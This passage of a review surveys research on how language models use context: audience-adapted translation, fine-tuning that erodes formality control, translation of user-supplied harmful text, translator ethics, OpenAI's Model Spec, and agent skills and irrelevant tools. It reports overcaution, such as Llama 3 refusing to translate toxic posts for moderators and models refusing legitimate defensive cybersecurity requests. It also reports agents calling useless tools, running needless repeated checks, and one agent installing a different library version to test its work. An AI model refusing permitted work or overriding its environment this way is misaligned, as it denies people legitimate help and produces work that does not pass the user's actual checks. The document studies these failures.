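The companies' own published translations came last, mostly because of their style, which counted about twice as much as accuracy in the scores. The specification reduced the errors the first expert found in ChatGPT's direct translations, but the second expert saw no improvement. Eighteen native English speakers, most with degrees in subjects such as accounting or finance, also ranked the versions by overall appeal. They slightly preferred ChatGPT's translations with the specification to those without it. They didn't see the Japanese, so they couldn't have noticed a mistranslation that read well.

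The specification described the readers but also asked for a suitable tone, so the study doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have adjusted its tone from the description alone. All 33 texts also had the same purpose, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT was adapting to investors or just writing more polished English. Testing this would require giving it the same text with a different audience, such as job applicants, and checking whether the translation changed appropriately.

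One of the companies, the airline ANA, built its statement around "waku waku", a Japanese expression for excitement. With the minimal prompt, ChatGPT wrote that excitement spreads between people, "bringing brightness and vitality to the world". With the specification, this became "brightening and invigorating the world". ANA's own translator kept "waku waku" and explained it for foreign readers. That sentence had a grammatical mistake, but the explanation adapted the text to its audience more than ChatGPT's rewording did. The companies' translations had the lowest average score on an automatic measure related to COMET, possibly because some contained additions like this explanation.

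Lai and Li (2026) tested the same idea on a newer model, GPT-5.2, in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*. The model translated four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, and two experienced translators agreed on a score out of 10 for each translation. The average was 7.84 with a basic prompt and 8.66 with a brief that gave the model a role and described the publication context, audience and purpose. Serious style errors fell from 2.0 to 0.5 per text. Ranking the prompts by BLEU score gave the opposite order, with the brief last.

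But a prompt that only assigned GPT-5.2 the role of a specialist in translating journalism scored 8.35, so more than half of the improvement was possible without any information about the readers. The full brief also mixed information about the audience with guidance on style, as the specification for investors did. The translations still contained about as many unidiomatic phrases as before, so the model apparently didn't infer everything that a Chinese newspaper reader would expect.

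### Training on translations can undo this

The general-purpose models in these tests responded to what a prompt said about readers and style. Further training on translations can make a model respond less, even as its ordinary translations improve. Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024), in *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, found this in LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), the models translated less literally, but they were worse at producing a requested level of formality, at translating technical text with the help of examples, and at translating whole documents. Adding text in a single language to the training data preserved these abilities and improved overall quality more than parallel text alone did. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports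 that larger fine-tuning sets caused greater losses while general translation quality kept rising, and that the pattern was similar for translation directions outside the training set.

Stap and colleagues started with base models and used examples in the prompt to show the formality they wanted. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* tested models that had already had instruction tuning and gave them the request in plain words, as a user would. The model that lost the formal Spanish "your", described in the previous section, comes from this study. The researchers also compared ways of preventing such losses. One was elastic weight consolidation, which discourages training from changing the parameters that matter most for other tasks. It adds a penalty to the translation loss:

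total loss = translation loss + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², summed over the parameters

Here θᵢ* is the value of a parameter before fine-tuning and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ estimates how much the parameter matters for a sample of general instruction data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a parameter therefore grows with its importance, so training changes an important parameter only if doing so reduces the translation loss a good deal.

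These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs. The last two columns are for translation from English into Spanish:

| Version of the model | Average on general benchmarks | Requested formality | Requested grammatical gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8 | 86.6% | 51.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 55.8 | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 65.1 | 55.5% | 18.2% |
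| With general and style-control examples added | 60.6 | 95.1% | 78.4% |

Elastic weight consolidation reduced the drop on general benchmarks from 11.0 points to 1.7, but did not help with formality or gender. A formality score of 55.5% is only slightly better than a model would get by ignoring the request. The gender prompts asked for the opposite gender to the one in the source sentence, so a model that ignored them would usually be wrong. When asked for a shorter translation, the model produced one shorter than its ordinary translation in 80% of cases before fine-tuning and 21% after standard fine-tuning. A developer who checked only the general benchmarks and COMET, which rose by a point, would have missed these losses.

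The researchers suggest that the parameters used for mathematics or programming hardly need to change when a model trains on translation, so the penalty can protect them. They think the parameters that control formality are active throughout the training, and that the penalty is too weak to hold them in place. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't measure how far individual parameters moved. The training prompts may also be part of the explanation, since they named a target language but never mentioned tone or gender. A model that ignored requests about either would have had no higher loss. The models that learned to write English whatever language the prompt named had the same kind of gap in their training.

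All of these tests measure whether a model follows explicit instructions about formality, gender or length. No prompt described a reader, so the study doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models could still infer a suitable style from a description of the audience. They seem unlikely to do so reliably, since they no longer responded to the word "formal".

With 1,600 examples of formality and gender control and 800 general ones added to its training data, the model followed these requests better than it had before fine-tuning, but the added examples used the same prompts as the test. A model trained instead on formality examples that asked for a formal or informal "form of address" scored 53.8% when tested with requests for a formal or informal "tone", slightly worse than with no such examples. Gender examples with different wording didn't help either. The model had apparently learned to respond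 to one particular phrase, whereas someone who knew why a customer might want to be addressed formally would treat the two requests as the same.

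## What do models do when the text to be translated is harmful?

Suppose a user asks a model to translate "Ich weiß, wo du wohnst" ("I know where you live") into English. If she received the message from a stranger and wants to know whether to call the police, she needs a translation as menacing as the original. But another user might make the same request because he wrote the message to frighten an English-speaking neighbour, and a translator who knew that purpose ought to refuse.

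### Harmful texts in ordinary tasks

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how often models carry out an ordinary task when the text the user supplies is harmful. They had an uncensored model write questions in ten categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and graphic violence, and answer each question five times. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and these became the test texts. Two people checked 400 of them and judged them all harmful.

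The researchers gave each text to nine models with nine different instructions. They asked each model to translate the text into traditional Chinese, polish it, summarise it, extend it, explain it or turn it into a story. They also asked for posts about a fictional ethnic group, either on the same topic or in the same style, and for ways to spread the text's contents to the public. The paper describes all nine tasks as harmless in themselves, which is debatable for the last one.

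The moderation classifier then labelled the responses, and Chu and colleagues calculated two measures. The first belongs to a task. If *t* is the number of texts and *h* is the number that led to a harmful response, then:

harmful response rate = h / t

The second belongs to a text, and is the number of the nine tasks for which it led to a harmful response. If a model translated and summarised a text but refused the other seven tasks, the text would score 2. Averaged for each model, the results were:

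| Model | Harmful responses per text, out of 9 | Harmful response rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.942 | 0.438 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.868 | 0.432 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.498 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 | 0.355 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.061 | 0.118 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.680 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.043 |

Both columns count the same responses, so the first figure should be nine times the second. For Llama 3 it is only about four times, so at least one of its figures must be wrong, but Llama 3 comes last in both columns. Newer models were not always more cautious, since GPT-5.2 produced more harmful responses than GPT-4 Turbo.

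Translation had the highest rate of any task, averaging 0.512 over the nine models, compared with 0.400 for summaries, 0.268 for extending the text and 0.071 for posts on the same topic. Qwen3's rate for translation was 0.956 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.614.

This is partly a result of how the study defines a harmful response. A summary can leave out the worst parts of a text, but an accurate translation of a threat still contains the threat, so for translation the rate mostly measures how often a model did what the user asked. A translation that helps a bully counts the same as one that helps his victim. The responses outside the 51.2% were not all refusals, either. The model might have softened the text, or the classifier might have missed the harm, since its labels matched people's judgments for only 81% of a sample of 600 responses.

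The test texts were synthetic, but this probably made little difference. When Chu and colleagues compared 184 harmful posts from the website 4chan with rewritten versions of them, the models behaved almost the same way with both. They responded differently to different kinds of harm. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 7.25 harmful responses out of nine to violent texts and 1.38 to hateful ones. If the classifier caught both kinds about equally well, the model's responses must have depended partly on what the texts said.

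Chu and colleagues suggest that models translate harmful text because their safety training focuses on harmful requests and rarely covers harmless requests with harmful text attached. They examined 500 records from a large public dataset of human preferences and found nothing that resembled a translation task. If they are right, this gap is similar to the one in the fine-tuning data that had no mention of tone or gender. But OpenAI and Google don't publish their training data, so the explanation can't be confirmed for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

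### Asking for a check first

A smaller experiment suggests that some models could recognise the harm but didn't act on it. Chu and colleagues asked six of the older models to translate the 94 hateful texts. One prompt simply gave the task. Another told the model to check first whether the text violated any rules, and to think and answer step by step. This time people, rather than the classifier, labelled the responses.

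With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful translation of every text. The share fell to 27.7% with the check, and was below 5% for the other five models. Models nearly always refused texts they judged harmful and translated those they judged acceptable. Chu and colleagues conclude that models can tell harmful from harmless content, but that "this ability is not always activated."

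Merx and colleagues found something similar with audiences. Gemma inferred a suitable style from a paragraph but made little use of it until it had written a description of the reader. In both cases, the prompt made the model write down a judgment before translating, and that judgment then influenced the translation.

The results could have other explanations. All 94 texts were hateful, so a model that flagged everything would have done just as well, and the experiment would need harmless texts to show that the models could tell hateful texts from harmless ones. The prompt also hinted that the user cared about violations, so a model might have recognised the hatred all along and taken the request for a check as a sign to stop. A third prompt, which told the models to skip any safety check, made little difference to most of them, but GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate rose by 23.4 percentage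 points. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo had been checking some texts without being told to, or it understood the instruction as permission.

Evidence from inside a network makes it more plausible that models have knowledge they don't use. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that in a multilingual model, a pattern of activity in the middle layers indicates whether a request is harmful. A separate pattern accompanies refusal and grows much larger in the later layers. The cosine between the directions of the two patterns stayed within 0.10 of zero. A cosine of 1 or −1 would mean they lie along the same line, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Adding the harm pattern at layer 10 made the words that begin a refusal more probable in the next few layers, but the effect disappeared before the output.

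A network can represent something as harmful without refusing. Later layers could still use the harmfulness pattern to help produce the refusal pattern, because a cosine near zero between them doesn't rule out a causal link. The paper is about why a model refuses more readily in some languages than others, so it supports Chu and colleagues' explanation only indirectly.

### Would a good translator refuse?

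Chu and colleagues say a professional translator would refuse to produce a harmful translation, so they treat each one as a failure. They support this duty to refuse by citing the *Code of Ethics* of IAPTI, an international association of professional translators and interpreters. They also expect a person with a conscience to stop work and report the problem.

The code is much less specific than that, and doesn't mention weapons or list kinds of text that members must refuse. It bars members from anything that could encourage acts "detrimental to the public interest", to the law or to their profession. Whether a translation does so depends on how someone will use it. The code's next clause requires members to keep clients' material confidential unless disclosure becomes unavoidable, which is hard to reconcile with a general duty to report it.

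Other professional codes emphasise impartiality. The *Code of professional conduct* (2013) of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting requires members to carry out all work entrusted to them "with complete impartiality". The Finnish translators' and interpreters' association, SKTL, tells interpreters to leave nothing out and not to let their own opinions affect their work. An interpreter who softened a threat that a witness was repeating in court would break that rule.

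Some translators think they should turn down offensive texts. *The Ethics of Non-Translation*, an essay on a website for translators, argues that a translator should decline any text that offends their conscience, such as a speech by a public figure with contemptible views about minorities. But a newspaper might want that speech translated so that voters could find out what he had said. The article *How ethical are codes of ethics?* criticises the professional codes on different grounds, arguing that no translator is really neutral. If that's right, translators can't escape responsibility by claiming to be impartial, but they still have to consider what the translation is for.

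Many people have good reasons to want harmful texts translated. A content moderator has to know what a post says before removing it. A historian may need a propaganda leaflet translated without its slurs toned down. Chu and colleagues mention Tarek Mehanna, whom a US court convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, partly because he had translated radical books and videos for a website. If those books were evidence in someone else's trial, the court might need its own translation.

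None of the nine prompts named a reader or a use, and the translation prompt specified only traditional Chinese. So the study can show, at most, that models fail to respond to harmful content, and it provides little evidence about whether they understand purpose. The request for ways to spread the contents to the public came closest to stating a purpose. Its harmful response rate was 0.145, far below the rate for translation, but the task also called for a different kind of response, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models were reacting to the purpose.

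Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ from theirs in context and intent, but they say excessive refusal can't occur in their test because the texts are too severe to belong even in an educational setting. This doesn't follow, because the woman who received the threat needs a translation more if the threat is severe. The researchers themselves had people read hundreds of these texts to study them.

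One of their suggestions is that a model could look up a professional code and follow it when translating. Under IAPTI's code, it should avoid harming the public interest and respect confidentiality. The model would still have to work out whether the person asking was the stranger or the woman he had threatened.

### Refusals that defeat the purpose

Llama 3 was the safest model in Chu and colleagues' ranking, but its refusals are a problem for content moderation. One way to detect toxic posts in many languages is to translate posts into English and run an English classifier on the translations. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that Llama 3 sometimes refused to translate posts because they were toxic, which left the classifier with nothing to classify. As a result, the posts that most needed attention were the most likely to be missed.

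Further training on translation data reduced Llama 3's refusal rate in every language tested. It also improved toxicity detection in 11 of 17 languages, though better translation may explain some of that. The drop in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the model better understands why moderators want translations, because the training might only have strengthened its tendency to translate whatever is in the prompt. That tendency would help a bully as much as a moderator.

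Models also refuse some texts that are barely objectionable. *MultiSlav* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 translate sentences from Flores-101, a standard test set. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 translations (0.55%) and PaLM 2 for 23 (0.12%). All of them involved subjects such as drugs, explosives, sex or racial stereotypes. One blocked sentence, "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded", might have come from a news report. It was translated into Polish but not into Czech. No plausible purpose would make it acceptable in one language and dangerous in the other, so the decision to block it can't have been based on purpose. The response was empty, so a filter outside the model may have blocked it.

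If models took purpose into account, a user could presumably avoid such refusals by explaining why they needed the text. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking models to translate the same harmful text for different stated reasons. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders also make similar requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made during a competition in which they defended computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

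| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders) | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

Requests that said the work was authorised had a higher refusal rate than those that didn't. The rate was 50% for requests that contained both an alarming word and a statement of authority, but the paper's other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

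Students may have been more likely to mention their role when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same pattern even if mentioning it had no effect. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the mentions of role and resubmitted the requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that mentioning a role caused some refusals. However, the paper describes the test as rewording refused requests, and some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt with the same wording.

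Campbell and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when given a numerical representation of the whole request, and 0.57 when its only input was whether the request contained alarming words or a statement of authority. They conclude that the models reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful ones, rather than to its intent.

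The models may have considered the stated purpose and distrusted it. A claim to be a defender should count in a user's favour only if honest users make it more often than attackers do, and attackers have an obvious reason to make it. Distrusting such claims might therefore be sensible in general but wrong for these students. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

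OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells models to translate, summarise or correct harmful text that the user has supplied, even if they would otherwise refuse to write anything like it. But the model must not add harmful material of its own, fill in missing details or correct dangerous instructions. The permission never covers sexual content involving minors.

Chu and colleagues tested the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. When it translated a violent text, it was usually behaving as its developer intended, so the translation is weak evidence that it failed to recognise the violence. Its responses when asked to extend a text are more troubling, because the developer's rule forbids adding harmful material. The classifier flagged 35.4% of these, though some of the flagged responses may have repeated the user's text without adding anything harmful.

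The permission dates back to at least the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, since the blogger thezvi listed it in a summary of that version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't list this rule among the changes they describe, but they also mention "a few other small changes" without explaining them.

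OpenAI's reasons for the rule are that the user already has the text, so translating it adds little risk, that many simpler tools could do the same job, and that there are legitimate uses, such as content moderation. OpenAI has therefore considered what translations are for, but a model could follow the rule without having learned any of these reasons.

The first reason is weaker for translation than for correcting spelling. People usually want a translation because they can't read a text or want to reach people who can't. Someone with weapon-making instructions in an unfamiliar language can't use them until they are translated. Chu and colleagues similarly point out that if a model translates advice on bullying from English into French, the advice can reach French-speaking bullies. The argument therefore depends largely on the second reason, that ordinary translation software would do it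 anyway. This is persuasive for a short threat, but less so for a long technical document, where small errors matter and a language model might translate much more accurately than the software.

The rules do make some decisions depend on a stated purpose. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, which InstructGPT once gave, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. It should also refuse to help anyone who reveals an illegal aim, even with information it would otherwise give. A good reason has less influence, because it isn't enough to get detailed instructions for making a weapon. This difference makes some sense, since people have a motive to invent good reasons but rarely bad ones.

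Under these rules, the model should translate "Ich weiß, wo du wohnst" for a woman who received it, but refuse to translate it for a man who says he wants to frighten his neighbour. If he gives no reason, it should translate the message for him too. The rules require models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

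## Do models notice when a tool or written procedure does not fit the task?

Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by reading files, running programs and calling other software. Users can give an agent written procedures for particular kinds of work, called agent skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format and compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. An agent skill is supposed to include a description of when to use its procedure, unlike a training record such as the one about the train to Ulm, which shows a translation but not when anyone would want one.

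Each agent skill is a folder containing a file of instructions that begins with a name and a short description. At the start of a session, the model sees only the names and descriptions of the installed agent skills. If it judges one relevant, it reads the rest of the instructions and opens any further files only as needed. To fill in a PDF form, for example, a model would open the agent skill for PDFs and then a separate file about forms. This saves space in the prompt, but the model has to decide whether a procedure fits before reading it.

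The description therefore matters a great deal. Agent Skills' *Specification* allows descriptions of up to 1,024 characters and says they should state both what the agent skill does and when to use it. Its example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." Its good example lists the operations and tells the model to use them when the user is working with PDFs or mentions forms.

This "when to use" text is the nearest thing to an explicit statement of purpose in any of the training or prompting methods discussed so far, but it can easily turn into a list of keywords. Someone who mentions a PDF may only want to know who sent it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define an agent skill as having four parts: a procedure, a rule for when to stop, an interface for calling it and an applicability condition. They write the condition as a function:

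C : O × G → {0, 1}

O is what the agent observes, G is its goal, and C is 1 if the procedure is appropriate. The goal is a separate input because a procedure can suit one request but not another about the same material. For example, an agent might have a skill for translating German railway notices, with instructions to use it when a passenger needs to act on one. A request to count the notices that mention Ulm concerns the same material but doesn't require translation.

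### Opening the right document

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, tested whether models open a relevant agent skill and then follow it. They took 79 agent skills from public collections and wrote 177 tasks for them, in areas such as software, databases and document processing. The requests didn't mention the procedure. The researchers scored each run for three things:

| Score | Meaning |
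|---|---|
| Trigger | 1 if the model opened the agent skill, otherwise 0 |
| Compliance | Weighted share of the prescribed steps that the model carried out |
| Boundary | Weighted share of the document's prohibitions that it respected |

The combined score for a run is:

score = Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

They ran eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs the commands it writes. These are some of the results in Claude Code:

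| Model | Opened the agent skill | Compliance, once opened | Boundary, once opened | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 0.625 | 0.723 | 0.613 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.597 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 0.592 | 0.698 | 0.501 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.267 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 0.576 | 0.464 | 0.190 |

GPT-5.5's 0.613 was the best combined score in either harness. GLM-5.1 opened the document in only a third of the tasks, but when it did, it followed the steps as well as Claude Opus 4.8. (Its combined score should be about 0.21, because unopened documents score zero. Another table in the paper gives 0.202, so 0.267 is probably too high.)

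GLM-5.1 opened the documents 70.6% of the time in Codex, so it would be wrong to conclude that it couldn't tell what they were for. GPT-5.5, by contrast, opened almost as many documents in Codex, but its compliance after opening them fell to 0.490.

Han and colleagues also put the full text of the agent skill into the starting instructions in Codex. Models then used the agent skill more often, with the biggest increases for those with uninformative names such as "tdd" (test-driven development). When a model used the agent skill under both arrangements, its scores were about the same. So part of the problem was that a name and a short description did not give the model enough information.

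The compliance score measures obedience more than understanding. The researchers dropped any requirement that a strong model would have met without the document, so the score covers only choices specific to that document. A model that understood the aim and achieved it in another sensible way would lose points.

Han and colleagues separately tested whether models avoid opening agent skills they don't need. They wrote 53 tasks that overlapped in subject with an agent skill but didn't require its procedure, and gave them to six models. The models that made the best use of relevant agent skills tended to be worse at leaving irrelevant ones alone. On most of the tasks, all six models made the same choice. They left the agent skill closed when the request clearly didn't match it, such as when it named a different software framework. They all opened it for some requests to write a document on the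 agent skill's subject. The models differed on nine tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened an unnecessary agent skill in seven of them.

Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, and those two may open documents more readily in general. GLM-5.1 made the mistake in only two of the nine tasks, but it also left two-thirds of the relevant documents unopened. A model that never opened any documents would never make the mistake, so a more informative measure would be how much more often each model opens a relevant document than an irrelevant one.

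Opening a document that doesn't apply is also a small mistake. People look inside a manual to find out whether it covers their problem, and a model that sees only a one-line description has good reason to do the same. The test counted this as a failure even if the model read the procedure, recognized that it didn't apply and did not follow it.

### The right subject and the wrong procedure

Agent skills often help. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which human-written skills raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average.

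 On 16 of the benchmark's 84 tasks, though, agent skills lowered the success rate. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for the causes of such failures. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task with an agent skill and either without one or with a similar one. If the first run failed and the other passed, they had a candidate for a failure caused by the document. After discarding doubtful and duplicate cases, they classified 125 failures by hand:

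| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent did something the task required, but did it wrongly | 46 |
| It left out something the task required | 36 |
| It put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| It worked in a different software environment from the one used to check the result | 13 |
| The procedure took so long that the agent didn't finish | 4 |
| The agent skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

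One task was to write a program that finds relevant passages in a set of documents and passes them to a language model. The user had to be able to change the length of the passages, their overlap, the number retrieved and the settings of the language model. The agent skill contained an example that covered all of these except the model settings. The agent treated the example as a complete list of what the user wanted, so it provided the other options but left out the model settings.

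Only two failures came from an agent skill that plainly didn't apply, but few irrelevant skills were available, because Dong and colleagues had selected ones with descriptions similar to those already matched to each task. The low count therefore doesn't show that agents are good at rejecting irrelevant skills. The researchers also studied only failures, so their figures don't measure how often agent skills cause harm. And since two runs of the same agent can differ by chance, attributing a failure to a skill depends partly on how the researchers interpreted the logs.

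In another 182 cases, both runs passed, but the audited run took more time and more tokens, and at least one of the two more than doubled. In 67 of these, most of the increase came from repeated tests, rebuilding and checklists after the main work was done. Checks are meant to find errors, and an agent that keeps running them on finished work resembles the game-playing agent that collected keys with no chests left to open. Some of the checks may still have been sensible, because the agent couldn't know in advance that it would pass.

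Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, examined what happens as the available documents fit less and less well. They used the 84 SkillsBench tasks, for which people had written tailored agent skills. Some of these came close to giving the answer. For a task about finding flood days at river gauges, they supplied the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. The researchers then made models search a collection of 34,198 public agent skills, first with the tailored ones included and then without them. Each cell below gives the share of runs that passed, followed by the share in which the model loaded any agent skill:

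| Agent skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored ones, supplied directly | 51.2% / 62.2% | 38.9% / 86.1% | 31.6% / 73.8% |
| Search, tailored ones included | 40.1% / 44.4% | 33.5% / 69.7% | 26.7% / 65.5% |
| Search, tailored ones removed | 38.4% / 16.3% | 19.8% / 37.7% | 19.7% / 54.8% |
| None | 35.4% / 0% | 21.8% / 0% | 20.5% / 0% |

The loading rates are the best evidence here that models notice a poor fit. When only general-purpose documents were available, Claude loaded one about a quarter as often as when it had tailored ones. Qwen's rate fell much less, from 73.8% to 54.8%. But each model searched for its own documents and ran in a different harness, so some of this difference may not be due to judgement.

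Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse with poorly matched agent skills than with none. The paper takes this as a sign that irrelevant documents can mislead weaker models. But each condition had 252 runs, so the drops amount to about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen, which could easily be chance.

Claude's restraint also led it to leave useful documents unread. When the researchers told it to load all the tailored agent skills, it passed 55.4% of the time, about four points more than when it chose for itself. Qwen missed useful documents too, and the same instruction raised its pass rate from 31.6% to 41.2%.

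In another experiment, the models attempted each task, then rewrote the retrieved documents to suit it. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the tailored agent skills. When the collection lacked those skills, rewriting made the documents look more relevant to Claude but not more useful, as its loading rate rose from 16.3% to 61.1% while its pass rate fell from 38.4% to 37.9%.

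### Tools with nothing to do

Tools offer a simpler test, because a tool is usually a single function with a fixed set of fields to fill in. If none of the available tools can help, the model shouldn't call any.

In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The only tool available checks for sales of Nintendo Switch games. It can't answer the question, but it has fields for a game's title and a region, and the user has supplied both. The researchers built 5,050 cases like this, in which every detail in the request fitted one field of the wrong tool and no field was left empty.

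Researchers tested five models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with tools at random, as earlier evaluations had mostly done, each model tried to call the tool in at most 0.16% of cases. With matching fields, the rate was between 10.5% and 41.9%. It kept rising as they added up to four more matching details, and reached 90.4% in the worst case.

To check that the fields were responsible, they kept the request the same and replaced one of the tool's fields with something the user hadn't mentioned, such as whether to include extra game content. Wrong calls fell by 58% in Qwen3 8B and by 83% in Watt-Tool 8B, a model tuned for tool use, even though the tool was useless for PlayStation games both before and after the change. The models had been responding partly to whether they could fill in the fields, which has no bearing on whether the tool would help the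 user.

Larger models make this mistake too, although the rate depends heavily on the test. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models responded correctly, on average, in 80.2% of a standard benchmark's cases with no relevant tool. Error rates among open-source models reached 37.5%. The paper suggests that insufficient reasoning ability is the likely cause.

### Reasoning can make it worse

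Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that training a model to reason made it more likely to invent or misuse tools, which is evidence against weak reasoning as the cause. For each of 296 tools, they wrote requests that a model could answer only with that tool, such as one for the current time in Park Forest Village, and then withheld the tool. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

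| Model | Errors with no tool | Errors with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

When it had no tools, Qwen3 usually replied that it couldn't answer, with or without reasoning. Giving it an irrelevant tool made errors much more common.

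Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B to use tools by reinforcement learning. When the training required written reasoning before each action, errors rose from 34.8% to 90.2% with no tool available, and from 54.7% to 100% with an irrelevant one. When it didn't, they rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. The model's scores on two instruction-following tests hardly changed, so it hadn't simply become worse at following instructions.

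The researchers conclude that the reasoning step is most closely linked to the increase. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28. It may have made more errors because it had learned more thoroughly that tool calls earn rewards. That would be a habit acquired from the training tasks, like that of the models that learned to always write in English. Such a habit can't be the whole explanation, because training on mathematics problems with no tools also raised the error rates.

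Reasoning had the opposite effect in Camassa and Shiller's experiments, where it helped models follow an instruction against the pattern of the conversation. Those models only had to keep to what the user had explicitly told them to do, while the models in Yin and colleagues' test had to conclude that they couldn't do what the user asked. Yin and colleagues also used small and fairly old models, so these results may not hold for the reasoning models of late 2026. In their test, telling the models to be careful helped only a little. Training them on preferred and rejected responses reduced the errors more, but made them noticeably worse at using tools when they should.

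A model may also lack information it needs, rather than a tool. Liu, Lin and colleagues partly tested this by adding a field for which the user had given no value. Models then called the wrong tool less often, but they already had a reason not to call it, since it was for the wrong console. A better test of missing premises would use the right tool, leave out something essential, such as the departure station in a question about trains to Ulm, and check whether the model asked for it.

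A translation request leaves nothing to do when the text is already in the target language. If asked to put "The train to Ulm is not running today" into English, a model should point out that the sentence is already in English or leave it alone. Rewriting it is unnecessary. But a model that returns the sentence unchanged may not have noticed that it was already in English, since Zhu and colleagues' English-writing models returned English text unchanged even when asked for German. To check, a tester would have to ask for the same sentence in both languages. A model that copies it for English and translates it for German has taken account of the language the text is in.

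### Missing the mismatch, or seeing it and going ahead

A model that calls the Nintendo tool may not have registered that the user asked about PlayStation. Or it may have registered the difference and called the tool regardless. Liu, Lin and colleagues looked for evidence inside the network. They switched off individual attention connections between parts of the prompt and measured the effect of each:

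effect = m(prompt) − m(prompt with the connection set to zero)

One version of m measures how strongly the model favours declining over calling the tool, so a connection with a large positive effect on it was helping to prevent the call. The researchers found one group of connections that seemed to check whether the tool served the user's goal, and another that seemed to match the user's details to the tool's fields. Whether the model made the call depended largely on which group was stronger. Adjusting the balance between the groups reduced errors by 80% in relative terms and left the models about as good at using tools in general.

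This suggests that the models often had some information about the mismatch but that the matching fields outweighed it, since adjusting the balance would have done little if there had been nothing to strengthen. The models may not have recognised the tool as useless in any fuller sense, because even a faint signal can become decisive when researchers amplify it. The main experiments also ran with reasoning turned off, so the models could not work through the problem in writing before acting.

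A log can show more directly what an agent noticed. In one of Dong and colleagues' cases, an agent had to add a file to an old copy of openpyxl, a program library for spreadsheets. The agent wrote that the old version was incompatible, installed a modern one elsewhere and tested its work with that. The work failed because the checker used the old copy. In the comparison run, the agent also noticed the problem, but it repaired the old copy by changing one line.

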